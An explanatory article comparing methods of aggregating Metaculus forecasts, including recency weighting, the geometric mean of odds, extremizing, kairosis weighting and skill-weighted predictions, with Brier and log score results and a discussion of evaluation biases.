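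In 2021 a forum user compared several ways of combining forecasts on 856 resolved binary questions from Metaculus. The typical question had about 80 forecasters. For each question, the user combined the forecasts from a stored snapshot (apparently the last one) using each method and calculated the Brier score, where lower is better. Metaculus stored the snapshots both with and without its recency weights, so the comparison used the weights the site applied.

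| Method | Brier score with recency weights | Brier score with equal weights | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.014 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.138 | 0.016 |

Recency weights mattered more than the choice of method. Compared with equal weights, they lowered the median's Brier score by about 10% and raised its log score from −0.417 to −0.380. Switching from the median to the best of the three methods would have gained only 0.005. The equal-weight scores come from a version with 847 questions, in which the recency-weighted scores were the same as in the table.

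Recency weights probably help most at the last snapshot, because old forecasts have had the longest time to go out of date. The comparison provides little evidence about how well the weights work in a question's first weeks. It also tested e^√n only against no weighting, so a gentler or steeper rule might have done even better.

The median beat the mean by only 0.001, and the user gave no margin of error. On the latest 330 questions, the gap was 0.003. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which studies the reasons people gave for their forecasts in tournaments, also found that the median generally did better than the mean.

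### The geometric mean of odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecast of 10% means odds of 1/9, and 50% means odds of 1. The geometric mean of the odds is the Nth root of the product of all N forecasters' odds. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the product is 1/9 and its square root is 1/3, which is a probability of 25%. The ordinary mean of the two forecasts is 30%.

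The two methods differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain. If one forecaster gives 50% and a second gives 1%, the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%. If the second forecaster gives 0.01% instead, the result drops to about 1%. The ordinary mean is about 25% in both cases.

That sensitivity is useful if a confident forecaster knows something, but not if the forecast is a joke. Suppose nine people forecast 50% and a tenth enters 0.1% as a joke. With equal weights, the median stays at 50%, the mean falls to 45%, and the geometric mean of odds falls to 33%. The 2021 comparison understated the benefit and risk of this sensitivity because its code grouped forecasts into whole percentages from 1% to 99%.

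In theory, the mean gives the largest guaranteed improvement in Brier score over picking a forecaster at random, and the geometric mean of odds gives the largest in log score. In the example with forecasts of 10% and 50%, the geometric mean of odds gives 25%, which improves the expected log score by 0.11 whether or not the event happens. But on the Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds did better on both scores, so this theory can't fully explain the result.

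A more likely explanation is that the crowd used to be too cautious. The geometric mean of odds tends to be closer to 0% or 100% than the ordinary mean, which helps when forecasts are too close to 50%. By Metaculus's measure, its forecasters were underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by only 4% from then until the comparison. On the latest 330 questions, the geometric mean's lead over the median had shrunk to 0.001 (0.090 against 0.091).

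The same discussion included tests of *extremizing*, which pushes a combined forecast further towards 0% or 100% by raising its odds to a power above 1. A power of 2.5 worsened the log score of the geometric mean from −0.370 to −0.386. In a later version with 899 questions, a power of 1.55 improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, but that power had been chosen because it worked best on those same questions. In a fairer test, the power was chosen each time from the previous 100 questions. Over about 200 questions, the extremized forecast scored almost the same as the median and the plain geometric mean.

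Another method, the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, looked even better at first, with a Brier score of 0.114. It lowers every forecast, which helped because Metaculus forecasters had been overestimating the chance of Yes. In a later rerun, it no longer had an advantage over the geometric mean of odds. When this many formulas are tested on the same few hundred questions, some will score well because they fit a temporary habit of the crowd. The gain from replacing the median is small and shrinking, and it doesn't look worth giving joke forecasts more influence.

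### Weighting by changes of opinion

The e^√n rule discounts an old forecast even if nothing has happened since. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025) proposed a method that looks for signs that opinion has changed. It weights each forecast by the probability that the latest shift in opinion came before that forecast.

The method works through the forecasts in the order they arrived and treats every gap between them as a possible turning point:

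1. It starts by assuming a 10% chance of a shift between any two consecutive forecasts, which makes a recent shift more likely than a distant one.
2. It sorts the forecasts into five equal bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and counts how many fall in each band before and after the possible turning point.
3. It raises the probability of a turning point that splits the forecasts into two groups, each concentrated in a few bands.
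4. It adds up these probabilities to get the weights, and takes a weighted median of the original forecasts.

The paper's main example is a question on whether Donald Trump would be US president in 2019. Forecasts rose during a burst of activity in early August 2017. As of 10 October, the method gave forecasts made after the burst weights between 0.8 and 1, and those made before it weights below 0.25. If the method finds no clear shift, it discounts older forecasts at a nearly steady exponential rate, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of discarding good old forecasts on quiet questions.

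Hassoun and colleagues tested kairosis on 650 binary questions, all from Metaculus, which were open for an average of 145 days and had an average of 893 forecasts. They scored each method at three evenly spaced times in a question's life. These are the results for the weighted medians:

| Weighting | Brier score | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.143 | 0 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.060 |
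| Newest 20% of forecasts only | 0.143 | −0.135 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | −0.211 |

The skill score is the proportion by which a method reduces the Brier score of the equally weighted median, averaged over questions. Kairosis was the only method to beat that median on every measure in the paper. The average skill score can mislead, though, because it magnifies small differences on easy questions. If the median gives an event a 2% chance, another method gives it 5%, and it doesn't happen, the other method gets a skill score of −5.25 for a trivial error. This is probably why using only the newest 20% tied on the Brier score but did worse on skill.

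Two simple ways of favouring recent forecasts failed to beat equal weights here, which seems to contradict the 2021 comparison. This probably means that recency weighting can be too steep. The exponential rule gave each forecast 10% less weight than the next newer one, so the newest ten held about 65% of the total. Under e^√n, with 900 forecasts, each of the most recent forecasts gets only about 1.7% less weight than the next newer one. The data also didn't identify individual forecasters, so someone who updated five times counted five times, whereas Metaculus counts only the latest forecast. And the 2021 comparison looked at the end of each question, while this test looked at three points along the way.

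Kairosis beat an unweighted median of all forecasts, but the paper didn't compare it with Metaculus's own rule, so Kairosis may or may not beat the Community Prediction.

### The crowd against its best members

Before Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction, one of its employees tested whether a small group of good forecasters could replace the crowd. For each binary question, the employee ranked forecasters by their reputation before the question opened, then recalculated the Community Prediction using only the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. The sample had 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, but only 175 with at least 200 and 27 with at least 600.

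The selected groups of good forecasters almost always did worse than the full crowd, and never clearly better. The best five also did worse than everyone else combined. Groups of 20 or more did better than the remaining forecasters on questions with fewer than 200 participants, but worse on average on questions with more participants. Removing the good forecasters made the crowd's predictions worse.

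Removing the lowest-ranked forecasters also made the crowd's predictions slightly worse, which surprised the employee. The ranking may have been a poor measure of skill. Newcomers started with a reputation of −0.5, so the filter may have removed many people who were new rather than bad at forecasting.

A reader objected that recency weighting might explain the whole result. The best forecasters may have forecast early and not come back, while the full crowd kept receiving new forecasts. Since the study averaged scores over time, ten excellent forecasts from one afternoon could score worse than a mediocre crowd that updated every week. The employee agreed that this was probably "at least a sizable part" of the explanation, but didn't know how to measure it. The reader suggested choosing the ranking method in advance and comparing the groups only at times when many people had just updated,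 which would separate skill from recency better than the original study did.

The study supports keeping the whole crowd when forecasters are volunteers who come and go. It doesn't show how well a small team would do if paid to update regularly. Across 90 data sets from elsewhere, selected groups did slightly better than full crowds, although that research used average absolute error, which isn't a proper score. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* tested selecting forecasts by the quality of their accompanying explanations, and fewer of its selection rules beat the median than beat the mean.

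### The Community Prediction against the Metaculus Prediction

The Metaculus Prediction weighted forecasters by their record and extremized the combined forecast. In the employee's study, it beat the other methods in most comparisons. Its advantage across the whole site depends on the questions and dates chosen.

The two were almost equal on questions resolved in 2021. A 2023 analysis that scored forecasts over the whole life of each question found a larger gap, with Brier scores of 0.127 for the Community Prediction and 0.122 for the Metaculus Prediction. The gap was larger still for forecasts made long before the answer was known:

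| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

The near-tie in 2021 may therefore understate how useful weighting by skill was. A year ahead, the difference of 0.034 is more than twice what recency weighting added in the 2021 comparison. But each row includes only questions that were open long enough, so the rows cover different sets of questions, and the last row has too few to mean much. It's also unclear how much of the advantage came from weighting by skill and how much from extremizing.

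One forum post made the much stronger claim that from 2015 to 2021 the Metaculus Prediction had outperformed the community median by 24% on binary questions and 9% on continuous ones. A critic checked Metaculus' track record page and found no selection of questions that gave 24%. Over all dates, the Brier scores differed by 4% to 6%. The Metaculus Prediction had existed only since June 2017, so the critic also looked at questions from July 2018 onwards. On those, the community median had the better (lower) Brier scores, 0.107 against 0.108 at resolution and 0.147 against 0.156 over all times.

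The person who made the claim replied that the 24% came from the Metaculus "postdiction", which applied the latest algorithm to old questions and calibrated it on all other questions, including ones that resolved later. On 885 binary questions, the postdiction's average log score was 0.519, which is 24% higher than the community's 0.419.

The critic had the better argument. Nobody could have used the postdiction when the questions were open, because it relied partly on information that only became available later. The percentage is also fairly arbitrary, because it depends on the starting point from which scores are measured. A plain log score on a binary question can't be above zero, so the track record page must have used a different starting point.

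### Numeric and date questions

On continuous questions, the Metaculus Prediction had a small but steadier lead. In the critic's figures for questions from July 2018 onwards, its average log score at resolution was 2.35, against 2.28 for the Community Prediction (higher is better). Over all times, the averages were 1.79 and 1.73.

The order was reversed on questions about artificial intelligence. In May 2023, Metaculus analysed 88 resolved continuous questions on that subject using the *continuous ranked probability score*. This is the average Brier score for the binary question "Will the answer be at or below this value?", taken over every value in the question's range. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, and a flat distribution over the range 0.172, where lower is better.

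The Community Prediction also had the better log score on these questions. One of the analysts explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and that extremizing increased its overconfidence. On 64 binary questions about AI, the Metaculus Prediction scored better, at 0.182 compared with 0.207 for the Community Prediction. The sample is small. In a simulation by Metaculus, even a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same average forecasts scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

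These figures compare two finished aggregates, and they don't show whether averaging the distributions, as Metaculus does, is better than combining them another way. Hassoun and colleagues also tried kairosis on more than 200 continuous questions, but reduced each forecast to a single value. Kairosis had an average skill score of 0.042 on those questions, with a standard deviation of 0.027, which is weak evidence that it improves on the plain median.

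### Testing the current rules

Most of these studies use the same pool of Metaculus questions from before 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate samples. Forecasts on questions about the same event also tend to be right or wrong together. If Metaculus asks five questions about one election, a single surprise can make all five forecasts wrong, so the sample contains less information than its size suggests.

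The timing of resolutions can also distort the scores. A question on whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve Yes next month, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline. The questions resolved so far therefore include too many early Yes answers. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the problem with 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus events, collected in August 2024. Of those events, 35 had already resolved although their scheduled dates were still in the future when the data was collected. The paper recommends leaving such events out when judging accuracy. Including them can also skew comparisons between methods, because they favour whichever method gives higher probabilities.

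No published test seems to cover the rules in force since Metaculus announced its changes to auto-withdrawal in June 2025. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), which brings together 11 Metaculus analyses from October 2024 to May 2026, uses the Community Prediction mainly as a benchmark for bots. In one possibly relevant result, a prompt tuned to bring a bot's forecasts closer to the Community Prediction did worse in live forecasting than the original prompt, averaging 2.76 points per question against 4.71. The paper offers several untested explanations, including that the Community Predictions were out of date.

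Applying the new expiry rule to old questions would be a useful start, but it would exaggerate the loss of forecasts. People who forecast in 2021 got no email warning that their forecast was about to expire, and some would have reaffirmed it if warned. A convincing test needs to use questions that opened under the new rule and compare the published Community Prediction with a version that also counts the expired forecasts.
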